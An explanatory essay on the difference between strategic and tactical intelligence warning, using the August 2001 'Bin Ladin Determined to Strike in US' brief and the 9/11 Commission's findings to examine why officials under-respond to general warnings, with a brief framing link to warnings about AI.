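# Strategic and Tactical Warning: Why Officials Often Do Not Act on General Warnings, and What This Means for Warnings about AI

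## What is the difference between strategic and tactical warning?

In intelligence work, warning means that analysts tell officials about a threat early enough for them to act. These officials are usually policymakers with the authority to order or fund a response. Analysts have long sorted warnings into two kinds. Strategic warning is notice that the level or character of a threat has changed, given before there are signs of any particular incident, so that policymakers can reconsider their preparations. Tactical warning is notice of a particular incident, including some or all of the perpetrator, target, time, place and method.

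Writers on intelligence have often complained that policymakers receive strategic warnings, believe them and then do little. Many public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are also strategic, because they describe a class of danger, such as AI-aided cyberattack, but not a specific incident, actor or date. How officials responded to earlier strategic warnings is therefore relevant to how they are likely to respond to these.

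The American vocabulary of warning took shape in the early Cold War. Cynthia Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* dates the specialty to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade prompted small, informal efforts to list what a foreign state might do before going to war. Each item on such a list is an indicator, which is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a threat is becoming more or less likely. After North Korea's attack in June 1950 caught the agencies largely by surprise, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly and continued for 25 years, with Grabo as one of its senior researchers throughout. She and her colleagues were mainly concerned with a military attack by a communist state, and that shaped what they meant by strategic and tactical warning.

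### Davis's definitions

The definitions that apply best to other dangers came later, from Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who wrote sixteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Strategic Warning*, Davis (2003) explains that analysts providing tactical warning look for the details of a specific incident: what it will be, who will carry it out, against what target, when and by what means. If they succeed, the defender can block or weaken the attack. In strategic warning, analysts report that an enemy has become more likely to strike, or has found new ways of doing harm, before they have indicators of a specific incident. They argue from inference and describe the danger in general terms. They hope to inform decisions about readiness, including which of many plausible threats deserve money, planning and perhaps pre-emptive action.

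Davis explains the relation between strategic and tactical warning with the example of a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come or how he will try to get in. She can still put up lights, which will deter some burglars, and fit better locks, which will stop some of those who try. An alarm will not keep out a determined burglar, but it will encourage him to grab what is nearest and run instead of ransacking the house. If the neighborhood becomes more attractive to thieves, she and her neighbors can organize patrols. These are all general measures, precautions that protect against a whole class of incidents, as a stronger cockpit door does in aviation.

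He then extends the comparison to the burdens of taking precautions. The householder pays for locks without knowing whether anyone will ever test them, and she also has floods and fires to insure against. She puts up with inconvenience and perhaps ridicule from her family. A tip-off about Thursday night would spare her from weighing most of this, though Davis doubts it would spare her from weighing all of it. Even an analyst with a sound tactical case, he writes, may struggle to move officials who remember earlier false alarms, meaning warnings after which no harmful event occurred, either because the analyst was mistaken or because someone prevented or postponed the event.

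Davis argues that analysts can reduce surprise but cannot eliminate it. Attackers learn from past attempts, and no intelligence service penetrates every plot. A small change of method or a little deception may be enough for an attack to succeed. He also reports an argument among intelligence scholars that a well-prepared government with no warning of a specific incident will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has one. The two kinds of warning also depend on each other, since analysts often need a strategic warning to secure the people and money they later use to find the specific plot.

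An analyst may give a strategic warning because she thinks a danger is likely and policymakers have overlooked it. She may also warn of a danger she thinks is unlikely, or whose probability she cannot estimate, because the damage would be so great. Davis's Cold War example is a Soviet nuclear attack. He cautions against relying on a single prediction, recalling that in September 1962 US agencies wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. He proposes judging warnings mainly by how much damage they help a government avoid, and much less by how accurately they predict events. Most of the reforms he recommends follow from this.

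### The same words in other hands

Grabo had defined the two terms by how much time remains before an attack, whereas Davis defines them by how detailed the warning is. She used "tactical warning" to mean notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacking forces are already moving or can no longer be recalled. Such a warning is useful to a military commander but leaves a policymaker no time to decide anything. She used "strategic warning" to mean any warning early enough to permit countermeasures, and she thought an intelligence service that first warns at the tactical stage has failed at its job. If an agent reported the hour and landing beaches of an invasion a month ahead, Grabo would call the warning strategic and Davis would call it tactical.

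The US military recognizes an operational level of war between strategy and tactics, and has tended to add a matching third level of warning. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, illustrates the three levels with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Strategic warning came three months ahead, when American and British services warned their governments while Russian leaders were speaking openly of annexing territory. Russian forces then mobilized and moved toward the border in large numbers, which gave operational, or ambiguous, warning. On February 19, days before the first bombardment, field hospitals went up near the border, and Copple counts this as tactical, or unambiguous, warning, though she is skeptical of the label "unambiguous." At one military planning session she attended, every officer offered a definition of unambiguous warning that the others disputed,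 and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they started.

Other sources distinguish the levels of warning differently. In an editor's note to Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Jan Goldman sorts them by who receives the warning. The 2017 handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning system, gives a rough time period for each level.

| Usage | What separates the levels | Strategic | Operational | Tactical |
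|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Detail | Changed danger, in general terms | (none) | A specific incident |
| Grabo, 1987 | Time left to respond | Early enough for countermeasures | (none) | Attack under way, or forces past recall |
| Goldman's note, 2002 | Recipient | National policymaker | Commander and senior intelligence officer | The fighting soldier |
| Defense Warning Network, 2017 | Time and stage of crisis | Months to years ahead | Typically days to weeks | Typically hours or less |
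| Copple | Clarity of the evidence | High-level political signs | Ambiguous military preparations | Final, supposedly unmistakable preparations |

Whether Pearl Harbor was a strategic or a tactical surprise depends on the definition. A columnist in Small Wars Journal observed in 2012 that some people regard the Japanese attack and the attacks of September 11 as strategic surprises because of their magnitude. He argued that both were tactical surprises under the CIA's definition. The US government had known for years about Japan's ambitions in the Pacific and had spent decades on a war plan. It also knew about al-Qaeda. In each case, it lacked the particulars of the attack. He reserved "strategic surprise" for events such as the Iranian revolution of 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which he said developed so quickly that policymakers had no chance to shift resources or build alliances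 beforehand.

Grabo's test of time remaining gives yet another reading of Pearl Harbor, in which the defenders had both strategic and tactical warning and made poor use of each. The US Navy issued a war warning on November 27, 1941, ten days before the attack. Copple recounts that on the morning of the attack, army radar on Oahu picked up the incoming aircraft about an hour before they struck, but the lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers.

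The label matters because it suggests a remedy. The obvious remedy for a tactical surprise is to collect more intelligence, while a failure of general preparedness has to be fixed by the people who set budgets and rules. Davis thought that whether strategic warning had failed before September 2001 "depends largely on where one places the goal posts."

### Proctor's objection, and his four functions

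Johnathan Proctor, a warning specialist on the intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs, thinks the agencies should phase out both terms. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) coded decades of directives, handbooks and scholarship, as well as responses from current practitioners, for recurring ideas. He found that official and scholarly definitions often contradict one another. Some authors separate strategic from tactical warning by breadth, as Davis does, and others by the rank of the recipient, the nature of the threat or the resources available to meet it. Those who separate them by time disagree on the period. One definition of strategic warning covers a period "not to exceed six months," while another runs from six months to two years.

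He thinks this causes practical harm. An office can cite a definition to claim work, or to avoid inconvenient work by saying that the threat falls outside its time frame. The word "strategic" also carries prestige, which makes anything called tactical look less important. And a threat that develops from a distant worry into a crisis may end up with no office responsible for it. Fixed periods also suit some threats badly. A military attack may take months to prepare, while responding to an emerging technology can require budget decisions years ahead.

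Proctor proposes replacing strategic and tactical warning with four functions, which he derives from the different ways a threat can surprise a government.

- *Exploratory warning* is the search for threats that nobody has noticed, or whose danger people have misjudged. It informs decisions about strategy and the allocation of resources.
- *Transition warning* is the close watch on one known threat, usually with indicators, to see whether it is moving from possible to probable. It informs decisions about when to put a plan into effect.
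- *Dynamic warning* belongs to the crisis itself, when commanders need exact and fast information about where and when. Proctor considers it roughly equivalent to tactical warning in its current sense.
- *Explicit warning* is the work of getting the message to a particular policymaker in a form that persuades. It runs alongside the other three from beginning to end, and it addresses the case in which officials are surprised even though someone warned them.

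The fourth function is the main improvement over the strategic-tactical scheme, because Proctor makes communicating the warning part of the job. The strategic-tactical scheme only classifies the analysis, and whether anyone understood it is a separate matter.

The old terms are still in use, and Proctor has since given a reason to keep Davis's version of them. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, Proctor (2025) reviewed a collection of sixteen case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School. The editors define strategic and tactical warning mainly by time frame and by how far an official can act on the warning, but Proctor judged that the cases, taken together, fit Davis's division most closely. That division is also convenient for asking why officials neglect general warnings, because it sorts warnings by content. Sorting by time alone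 would put a vague warning and a detailed one in the same class if they arrived on the same day.

### Specificity is a matter of degree

Davis's division also has a weakness, because there is no clear line between general and specific. Proctor notes that an analyst can describe a threat at any level of detail. The analyst can say that one country may attack another, say that it will use light infantry and artillery to seize a small piece of territory, or write out a "road to war" with the order of battle on both sides. The specificity of a warning is the number of such details it includes about who, what, where, when and how.

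Consider three warnings, all invented, that a health ministry might receive:

1. Criminal groups are getting better at breaking into hospital computer systems, and the damage from such attacks will probably grow over the next two years.
2. A gang that shut down two clinics last spring has been buying stolen staff passwords from hospitals in the northern region, and will probably attack one of them this winter.
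3. On the night of Saturday the 14th the same gang will lock the patient records at Northgate Hospital, using a password it stole from the firm that services the scanners.

Number 1 is a category-level strategic warning, with no perpetrator, particular hospital or date. The ministry can respond with general measures, such as backing up records and training staff better, but it will have to pay for them at every hospital it runs. Number 3 has enough specific details to be tactical by any count, and Northgate can respond by cancelling one password.

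Number 2 is harder to classify. It specifies a perpetrator, a method, a region and a season, and it counts as tactical by Davis's list because it concerns an attack that someone is preparing. But the manager of a northern hospital who reads it still does not know whether the gang will choose her hospital, or on which night, and much of what she can do is what she would already have done in response to number 1. After an attack, the analyst could say in good faith that she had given specific warning, and the manager could just as sincerely reply that it was not specific enough to act on. Timing complicates the classification further, because Grabo would call number 3 strategic if it arrived three weeks early.

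Details also tend to come late. Proctor describes a paradox in which warnings are more ambiguous and less likely to prompt a decision when there is plenty of time to act, but many options are gone by the time analysts are confident enough to prompt one.

### From the first sign to the response

Any warning, general or specific, must pass through several steps before it is useful. Copple borrows a four-part chain from the scholar Thomas Mahnken. The intelligence service either observes what an enemy does or misses it. Analysts then interpret the information, perhaps wrongly. They present their interpretation to decisionmakers, who choose whether to act. Those who act may still do the wrong thing. Proctor summarizes a longer CIA account, called the "fragile chain of warning," in which a break at any link makes the whole chain fail. With some additions from Davis and Grabo, there are six steps: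 collection, analysis, communication, belief, decision and action.

The radar operators on Oahu completed the first step, but the process failed at the second, when the lieutenant mistook the aircraft for American bombers. Grabo insists that communicating a warning is harder than it sounds. She holds that a warning does not exist until the analyst has conveyed it to the policymaker, who "must know that he has been warned." Proctor complains that in practice many warnings go out inside slides and routine papers, in the hope that the reader will notice them.

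An official can receive a warning and still not believe it. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, is supposed to have told an intelligence officer, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Copple writes that Germany and France were caught off guard in early 2022 because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious about invading Ukraine. Much depends on receptivity, the official's readiness to listen, believe and act. Receptivity depends on trust, and Proctor finds that repeated personal contact between analyst and official does much to build that trust.

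An official can believe a warning without acting on it. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a Cipher Brief article by a former US intelligence officer, divides the work of warning and response among three jobs. The intelligence producer's job ends with the warning, the policymaker's begins with a decision, and the implementer's begins at execution. The article argues that nobody is responsible for the coordination that comes between the warning and the decision.

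Specialists disagree about the point in this chain at which a warning succeeds. Proctor found that in the older literature, a warning succeeds only if someone acts on it. The practitioners he spoke to overwhelmingly preferred a lower bar, which is that the warning should prompt a decision, even a decision to do nothing. Their position has some merit, because an official who weighs a warning carefully and concludes that the precaution would be worse than the risk has not obviously failed. But it also suits intelligence services, because it lets them count a warning as a success even when nobody acts on the threat.

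Grønning and Stenslie divide warning failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not communicate it. In a Type B failure, the service gives the warning and policymakers do not act on it. Proctor notes in his review that some cases don't fit clearly into either type. A warning on page nine of a routine paper is a likely example, because analysts will say they gave the warning (Type B) and policymakers will say it was never properly communicated to them (Type A).

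The warning-response gap is a Type B problem in which policymakers fail to act in proportion to a warning they have received. They usually take some action, but less than the warning calls for. For example, Copple reports that US agencies presented their work before Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a model of collection and analysis. The former officer in The Cipher Brief agrees that the agencies were right, but still considers the response a failure because governments imposed the most consequential sanctions and substantially increased lethal aid to Kyiv only after Russian forces had crossed the border.

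On Davis's definitions, the September 11 attacks followed a Type A failure of tactical warning and a Type B failure of strategic warning. Nobody gave officials the date, the flights or the targets. But Davis reads the public record as showing that, in the months beforehand, the intelligence agencies said clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was likely and becoming more so. Their best-known warning appeared on August 6, 2001 in the President's Daily Brief (PDB), the short set of intelligence articles that the president and a few senior officials receive each day. Davis concludes that many responsible officials received the strategic warning and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match.

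## What did the August 2001 brief on Bin Ladin say, and what did officials do?

On August 6, 2001, a CIA briefer in Crawford, Texas, presented President George W. Bush with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." It filled a page and a half of that day's President's Daily Brief (PDB), which at the time went to only six people. The White House released the article on April 10, 2004, under pressure from the 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats created by Congress and the president to investigate the attacks. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed more than 1,200 people and reported without dissent. Because of its work, we can follow this warning in unusual detail from the analysts who wrote it to the agencies that might have acted on it.

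### The threat reports of summer 2001

The article came after months of alarming reports, which the Commission described in a chapter titled *The System Was Blinking Red*. In May, Cofer Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, put the threat level at 7 out of 10, compared with 8 during the millennium alert of December 1999. Reports surged in June. On June 25 Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator at the National Security Council (NSC), told national security adviser Condoleezza Rice that al-Qaeda personnel had warned of a pending attack in six intelligence reports. Three days later he wrote to her that the signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo." An advisory in late June gave a high probability of "spectacular" attacks with numerous casualties. CIA director George Tenet later said that by late July things could not "get any worse."

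Few of these reports included a time, place, method or target. Most pointed overseas, to Saudi Arabia, Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Yemen and possibly Rome. Some officials suspected a bluff. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, told Tenet that Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz questioned the reporting, and one theory was that Bin Ladin wanted to study how the United States reacted. Tenet replied that the reporting was convincing. A senior official in the Counterterrorist Center told the 9/11 Commission that he and a colleague had considered resigning to go public with their fears.

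In mid-July, new reports indicated that Bin Ladin had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months, but not abandoned them. Clarke told Rice on July 27 that the spike in reports had stopped, but he urged her to keep readiness high through August. The article reached Bush as the alarm was easing. The 9/11 Commission could not establish whether any of the summer's reports had been about the September 11 plot.

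### The claims in the brief

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA wrote *Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US* (2001) in response. By the 9/11 Commission's count, it was the 36th item about Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda in the President's Daily Brief that year, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country. It made eleven main claims, with the following details.

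| Claim | Who | Where | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Ladin has wanted since 1997 to attack inside the US | His followers | United States | None | Example of the 1993 World Trade Center bomber |
| He wanted to retaliate for US missile strikes in 1998 | Bin Ladin | Washington | None | None |
| In 1998 he planned to exploit an Egyptian operative's access to the US | The operative | United States | None | None |
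| He knew of Ahmed Ressam's failed plot, which his lieutenant Abu Zubaydah had encouraged | Ressam, Abu Zubaydah | Los Angeles airport | 1999 | None |
| His 1998 embassy bombings show that he prepares for years and persists after setbacks | Bin Ladin | Kenya, Tanzania | Years of preparation | Surveillance beforehand |
| Al-Qaeda members have lived in or visited the US for years and apparently have a support structure | Members, some of them US citizens | United States | None | None |
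| In 1998 a cell was recruiting young Muslim Americans for attacks | A cell | New York | None | None |
| An uncorroborated 1998 report had him planning to free prisoners by hijacking an aircraft | Bin Ladin | None | None | Hijacking for hostages |
| FBI information indicates "patterns of suspicious activity" | Nobody named | Federal buildings in New York | Recent | Hijackings or other attacks |
| The FBI has about 70 full investigations related to Bin Ladin | None | Throughout the US | Current | None |
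| A caller told a US embassy in May that supporters were planning attacks | A group already in the US | United States | None | Explosives |

None of these claims gave a date for an attack. The perpetrator was clear, and four claims named an American city, but the methods were either vague or different from the one the hijackers used. By Davis's definitions, this was a strategic warning with a few tactical details, many of them three years old. The analysts gave a reason to take old reports seriously by noting that Bin Ladin planned his attacks years ahead. They did not estimate how likely an attack was or recommend any action.

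### How well the claims held up

The Commission later investigated each assertion and published the results in its *Notes*. The evidence of current activity was weak. The only report from that period mentioning a hijacking came from someone who had walked into an FBI office, and officials judged that person a fabricator. Neither the CIA nor the FBI could corroborate the anonymous call to the embassy in the United Arab Emirates.

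The "surveillance" of federal buildings in New York consisted of four photographs. The man who took them had an appointment in one of the buildings about his citizenship application, and he told the FBI that a co-worker in Indiana wanted to see what New York looked like. When the co-worker heard that the FBI had been asking about him, he fled without his last paycheck. Investigators found that he had used forged identity documents, but they never located him. The FBI closed the case in June 2003 without connecting the men to terrorism.

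Officials at a White House (2004) briefing said that a CIA analyst had inferred the "patterns of suspicious activity" herself after talking to an FBI colleague. The phrase reads like an FBI finding, and commissioners treated it as one when they questioned Rice in public. The analyst had connected the rise in threat reports with a statement by a defendant in the East Africa embassy bombings trial. The defendant had told the FBI that Bin Ladin would retaliate if the court convicted the defendants, and it convicted four of them on May 29. The analyst also knew of the photographs, which seemed to show someone watching the courthouse.

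The article's reassuring count of 70 FBI investigations was also unreliable. According to the 9/11 Commission, the FBI reached that number by counting each person under investigation separately and including fund-raising cases. One case concerned a dead person, four concerned people who had long been in custody, and eight had closed well before August 6. The CIA added the number after sending the FBI analyst a draft to review, so she never saw it in the text.

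Bush told the Commission that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. In a later chapter, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the commissioners write that the CIA had only repeated what the FBI told it, and that "No one looked behind the curtain." Rice still cited the figure in April 2004 as evidence that the FBI was pursuing al-Qaeda cells. Two days later, officials at a White House briefing admitted that they had no details of the investigations. If officials had called the FBI in August 2001, they might have learned that the count was inflated, and they might have asked the more useful question of what the bureau's field offices were doing about the threat.

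### Warning or history?

Bush told the Commission that the article was "historical in nature." He said he had known since becoming president that al-Qaeda was dangerous, and that his administration would have acted if his advisers had told him there was a cell in the United States. The day after the article's release, he said it contained "nothing about an attack on America," only intentions (quoted in Saylor Academy's *Memo Example*).

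The two officials at the White House briefing gave the fullest defense of this view. They spoke anonymously, but the National Security Archive (2004) identified them as Jim Wilkinson, the NSC's spokesman, and John Bellinger, its general counsel. They said that 14 of the article's 17 sentences were about the past, one mentioned the FBI's investigations, and two described recent incidents (the photographs and the embassy call). Agencies were already looking into both incidents. The Counterterrorism Security Group (CSG), an interagency committee that Clarke chaired, had met about the call on May 17, two days after it came in. The officials said that embassies receive hundreds of such calls and that this one was no more credible than the others. A fact sheet of the same date, in USINFO's *White House Releases Text of Declassified Intelligence Briefing* (2004), adds that the CIA had not raised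 the possibility of using planes as weapons.

But two CIA analysts who helped prepare the article told the 9/11 Commission that they had seen it as a chance to convey their view that the threat of an attack inside the United States was "both current and serious."

Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning. In the National Security Archive's *Excerpts from April 8, 2004 Testimony of Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2004), Rice told the commissioners that threat reporting means "something is going to happen here and at this time." When commissioner Timothy Roemer asked her what a warning was, if the August article was not one, she said it was something that "suggests that an attack is impending." She applied the same test to remarks intercepted that summer, reading several aloud and objecting that they did not reveal when, where, who or how (PBS, 2004). A tactical warning gives these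 details, and no agency had given her one about the United States. Roemer thought that a report of a coming attack on the country should have been enough to bring the heads of the main departments together. He complained that they had met 33 times in seven months on subjects such as Iraq, China and missile defense, but never solely on terrorism.

Rice and the other officials described the text accurately. Most of the evidence was old, and none of it pointed to a particular operation. But old evidence can support a judgment that a danger is current, especially when the attacker is known to prepare for years. The article's weakness as a warning is that it did not state that judgment explicitly. The president had to infer it from the title and a list of past events, and he concluded that the article was about history. Proctor's explicit warning function is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

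### After August 6

Neither the Counterterrorism Security Group nor the National Security Council met in response to the brief to discuss a possible strike in the United States. The 9/11 Commission found no indication that Bush and his top advisers discussed the subject again before September 11. Bush did not recall raising the brief with the attorney general. Tenet visited Crawford on August 17 and joined the president's briefings from August 31, but he remembered no conversation about a domestic threat. Late in August, a foreign intelligence service reported that Abu Zubaydah was considering attacks in the United States, but it gave no target, time or method.

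The attorney general, the FBI director and Clarke, who were responsible for domestic security, received the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief instead of the PDB. This brief was similar but went to more people and contained fewer secrets. On August 7 it carried an article with the same title as the PDB's, but the CIA had removed the references to hijackings, the photographs, the embassy call and the FBI investigations. The agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, later testified that the CIA wanted to protect ongoing investigations, had received the FBI's information only orally and had no clear rules about what to include.

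### The response abroad and at home

Officials had responded quickly to the summer's threats overseas. On June 21 US Central Command raised the alert level for troops in six countries to Delta, the highest. The Fifth Fleet moved out of its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Emergency response teams were ready to leave on four hours' notice. By July 3 Tenet had asked roughly 20 friendly intelligence services to detain particular al-Qaeda members and to harass cells linked to the group. Foreign governments detained several operatives, and the 9/11 Commission thinks this may have prevented attacks on two or three US embassies.

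On July 5, the CSG gathered several domestic agencies for a briefing on the threat, including the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Customs and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). The CIA's briefing focused on overseas threats. Those present later said their hosts had told them not to disseminate the information, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but could not send advisories to the field. An NSC official recalled instead that they were told to go back and "do what you can," within the rules on classified material. The INS representative asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one. The Customs representative did send out an advisory, but he based it only on past events, such as the Ressam case.

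The FAA could order new security procedures, but none of its orders that summer strengthened security at checkpoints or on board aircraft. It held 27 special briefings for airlines between May 1 and September 11, and only two covered hijacking, both about the threat overseas. In a CD-ROM presentation to airlines and airports, the agency mentioned suicide hijackings but added that there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction."

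Rice believed the FBI had told its 56 field offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely and to contact informants. The 9/11 Commission looked for this order but could find only an April 13 message, which asked for information about Sunni extremism and did not mention a threat inside the United States. On a July 19 conference call, Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, told the heads of the field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to find out whether anyone was planning one. The head of the Miami office did not learn how high the threat was until after September 11. Attorney General John Ashcroft said he had assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do, and acknowledged in retrospect that this was a dangerous assumption.

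Clarke objected to the idea that nobody had alerted the domestic agencies. In an email to Rice four days after the attacks, he wrote that the agencies had known the CSG expected a major al-Qaeda attack, possibly in the United States. But they could not tell from this what to do. The guidance had been just as general a year earlier, when NSC staff met officials from the INS, Customs and the FBI, noted that there was no information about attacks in the United States, and asked them to have their officers "remain vigilant."

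### Was the missing detail the cause?

The contrast between the two responses seems to show that officials act on specific warnings and neglect general ones. The 9/11 Commission's account gives some support for this. Officials quickly closed the embassy in Yemen because of a threat against it, whereas the possible threats in the United States were vaguer. When a report did not give a location, officials presumed the attack would be overseas.

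However, the two groups of agencies differed in other ways. Roger Cressey, who worked on counterterrorism at the NSC, told the Commission that the agencies operating overseas had experience with such threats and a "playbook" for responding to them. The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. Cressey also said that officials trusted the overseas reports more. According to the 9/11 Commission, most of those reports came from signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, while almost all the information about domestic threats came from human sources. Responsibility was also less clear at home. Hadley said that he and Rice had not thought it was their job to coordinate the domestic agencies, and had relied on Clarke's group to connect foreign and domestic threats.

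Because so many things differed at once, we cannot tell from this case how much the missing detail mattered. Some of the overseas measures suggest that it mattered less than it seems. Central Command put troops in six countries on alert together, which looks more like a response to a dangerous region than to a plot against a particular base. Commanders could take such general measures because they had procedures for them. Domestic agencies were also capable of mobilizing, as they had during the millennium alert. A fairer test of specificity would compare more and less detailed warnings sent to the same agency, with the same plans and the same trust in the source.

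### The late leads

Some people in the domestic agencies had specific information that summer. The best lead concerned Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two future hijackers. The CIA had tracked them to a gathering of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000 and lost them in Bangkok. It knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, and by March 2000 it had a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI about the visa and the flight.

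In July 2001 an FBI analyst working at the CIA began to go through the old cables, which a CIA official had asked her to do in her free time. On August 21 she found the one about Hazmi's flight and understood at once what it meant. The next day the INS told her and a colleague that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on July 4. The CIA had both men added to the watchlist on August 24. Four days later the colleague sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She marked it "Routine," which gave the office 30 days to respond.

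She also kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search, because she misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with them. One of them replied angrily that "someday someone will die." One agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, did the search. He checked local records and the hotel on Mihdhar's entry form, and on September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission believes that a larger and different search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though it would also have taken luck. The government could have held both for immigration violations, which might have disrupted the plot.

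The FBI's Minneapolis office learned of Zacarias Moussaoui on August 15. He knew little about flying but was paying for training on a Boeing 747 simulator, and he had $32,000 in a bank account that he could not plausibly explain. The local agent suspected that he might be planning to hijack a plane. This specific information did produce quick action, and the INS arrested him for overstaying his visa. But the agents could not search his laptop. They sought a special intelligence warrant, which required evidence that he was an agent of a foreign power, and FBI headquarters thought their evidence was too weak. When someone at headquarters complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up," a Minneapolis supervisor answered that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

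An FBI agent in Phoenix had warned headquarters in a July memo that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended contacting the schools and checking the visas of their applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11. The 9/11 Commission doubted that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, because the agent was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft. But it thought that doing so might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

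Tenet received a briefing on Moussaoui on August 23 titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." He saw it as an FBI case and did not mention it to the White House. Pickard did not hear about Moussaoui, or about the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi, until September 11. The president and his advisers had only a general warning, and the people working on these cases did not connect the specifics they had to that warning. The FBI marked the Mihdhar search "Routine" three weeks after the CIA gave Bush an article about an attack inside the United States. Davis's point that strategic warning helps to secure resources for finding a specific plot applies here, because the working-level agents lacked the help that a higher priority would have given them.

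### The Commission's four failures

In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the Commission attributes the attacks to failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The 9/11 Commission's report describes a failure of imagination, in which the government had thought of the relevant dangers but did not develop those ideas further. In July 1995 the intelligence agencies issued a national estimate, a formal assessment for senior officials, which predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. They updated it in 1997 and completed no other estimate on terrorism before September 11. FAA analysts considered a suicide hijacking in August 1999 but judged it unlikely, because it would not give al-Qaeda a chance to bargain for prisoners. The Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists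 might use an aircraft as a weapon, or chose signs of such an attack to watch for, such as suspected terrorists training to fly large jets. The Commission concluded that the methods of warning developed since Pearl Harbor did not fail, because they "were not really tried."

Diplomacy and covert action were not working, and both the Clinton and Bush administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. The failure of policy was that neither found a response in between. The United States warned the Taliban four times between 1998 and 2001 that it would hold them accountable for further attacks, but neither president retaliated for the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000. The 9/11 Commission admits that its lesson is hard to apply, because a major effort is hardest to mount "while a problem still seems minor."

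The government's capabilities were weakest at home. The North American Aerospace Defense Command had practiced responding to hijacked aircraft, but only ones coming from overseas. The FAA responded to specific and credible threats but did not examine its security system as a whole.

The 9/11 Commission explains the failure of management by comparing the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to make them work as a team. For example, Tenet wrote in a December 1998 memo, "We are at war," and called for an effort that spared no people or money. The head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and that the memo was meant for everyone else.

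### Did officials believe the warning?

Davis concludes that officials received and believed the strategic warning, but notes that some observers call it an "inconvenient warning." In their view, senior officials accepted that the threat was real but were less committed to that judgment than if they had reached it themselves, so they were unwilling to bear the expense, inconvenience and quarrels with interest groups and agencies that a response would have involved.

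The 9/11 Commission, which had far more documents, thought the belief was weaker than that. Clinton, Bush and their top advisers all told the commissioners that they had understood Bin Ladin was a danger. But the commissioners did not think, based on the character and pace of the officials' policies, that they had fully understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. "At some level that is hard to define," the commissioners wrote, the threat "had not yet become compelling." Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. A week before the attacks, Clarke asked Rice in a note, "Is al Qida a big deal?" He wrote that one school of thought implicitly treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and that if this view was right, existing policies might be proportionate. Even Clarke, when he urged her to imagine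 the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

The Commission's version fits the evidence better, because the agencies were less clear about an attack inside the United States than Davis suggests. On July 2 the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the country, though it could not rule one out. The CIA's July 5 briefing for Ashcroft covered only threats abroad, and the August 6 article was the first PDB item that year on an attack at home. Officials seem to have believed that al-Qaeda would attack Americans soon, probably overseas and on a scale they had seen before. They did quite a lot about that danger, but their response fell furthest short on the threat of an attack at home, which the agencies had stated least clearly.

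It is also uncertain whether a fuller response would have stopped the attacks. The 9/11 Commission reports that Clarke admitted his policy advice would not have prevented them, even if the government had immediately accepted it and acted on it. According to the White House officials, the recommendations Bush's advisers were receiving concerned measures abroad, such as going into Afghanistan and using the Predator drone. By the summer of 2001, most of the hijackers were already in the United States.

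General security measures at home had a better chance of working. The 9/11 Commission lists several that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, new instructions for crews and searches of passengers flagged by the airlines' prescreening system. Rice agreed at the April hearing that hardened cockpits would have made a difference, but said the government could not have fitted them during a three-month spike in threats. Searches would have taken less time to introduce. On the morning of September 11, the prescreening system flagged eight of the 19 hijackers and an airline employee picked out two more, but under the rules this affected only how their checked bags were handled. Searching the ten men would have required no knowledge of the plot, though it might not have stopped them. At Dulles airport, outside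 Washington, two hijackers set off metal detectors twice, and screeners checked both with a hand wand and let them through.

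## Why do officials hold back when they believe a general warning?

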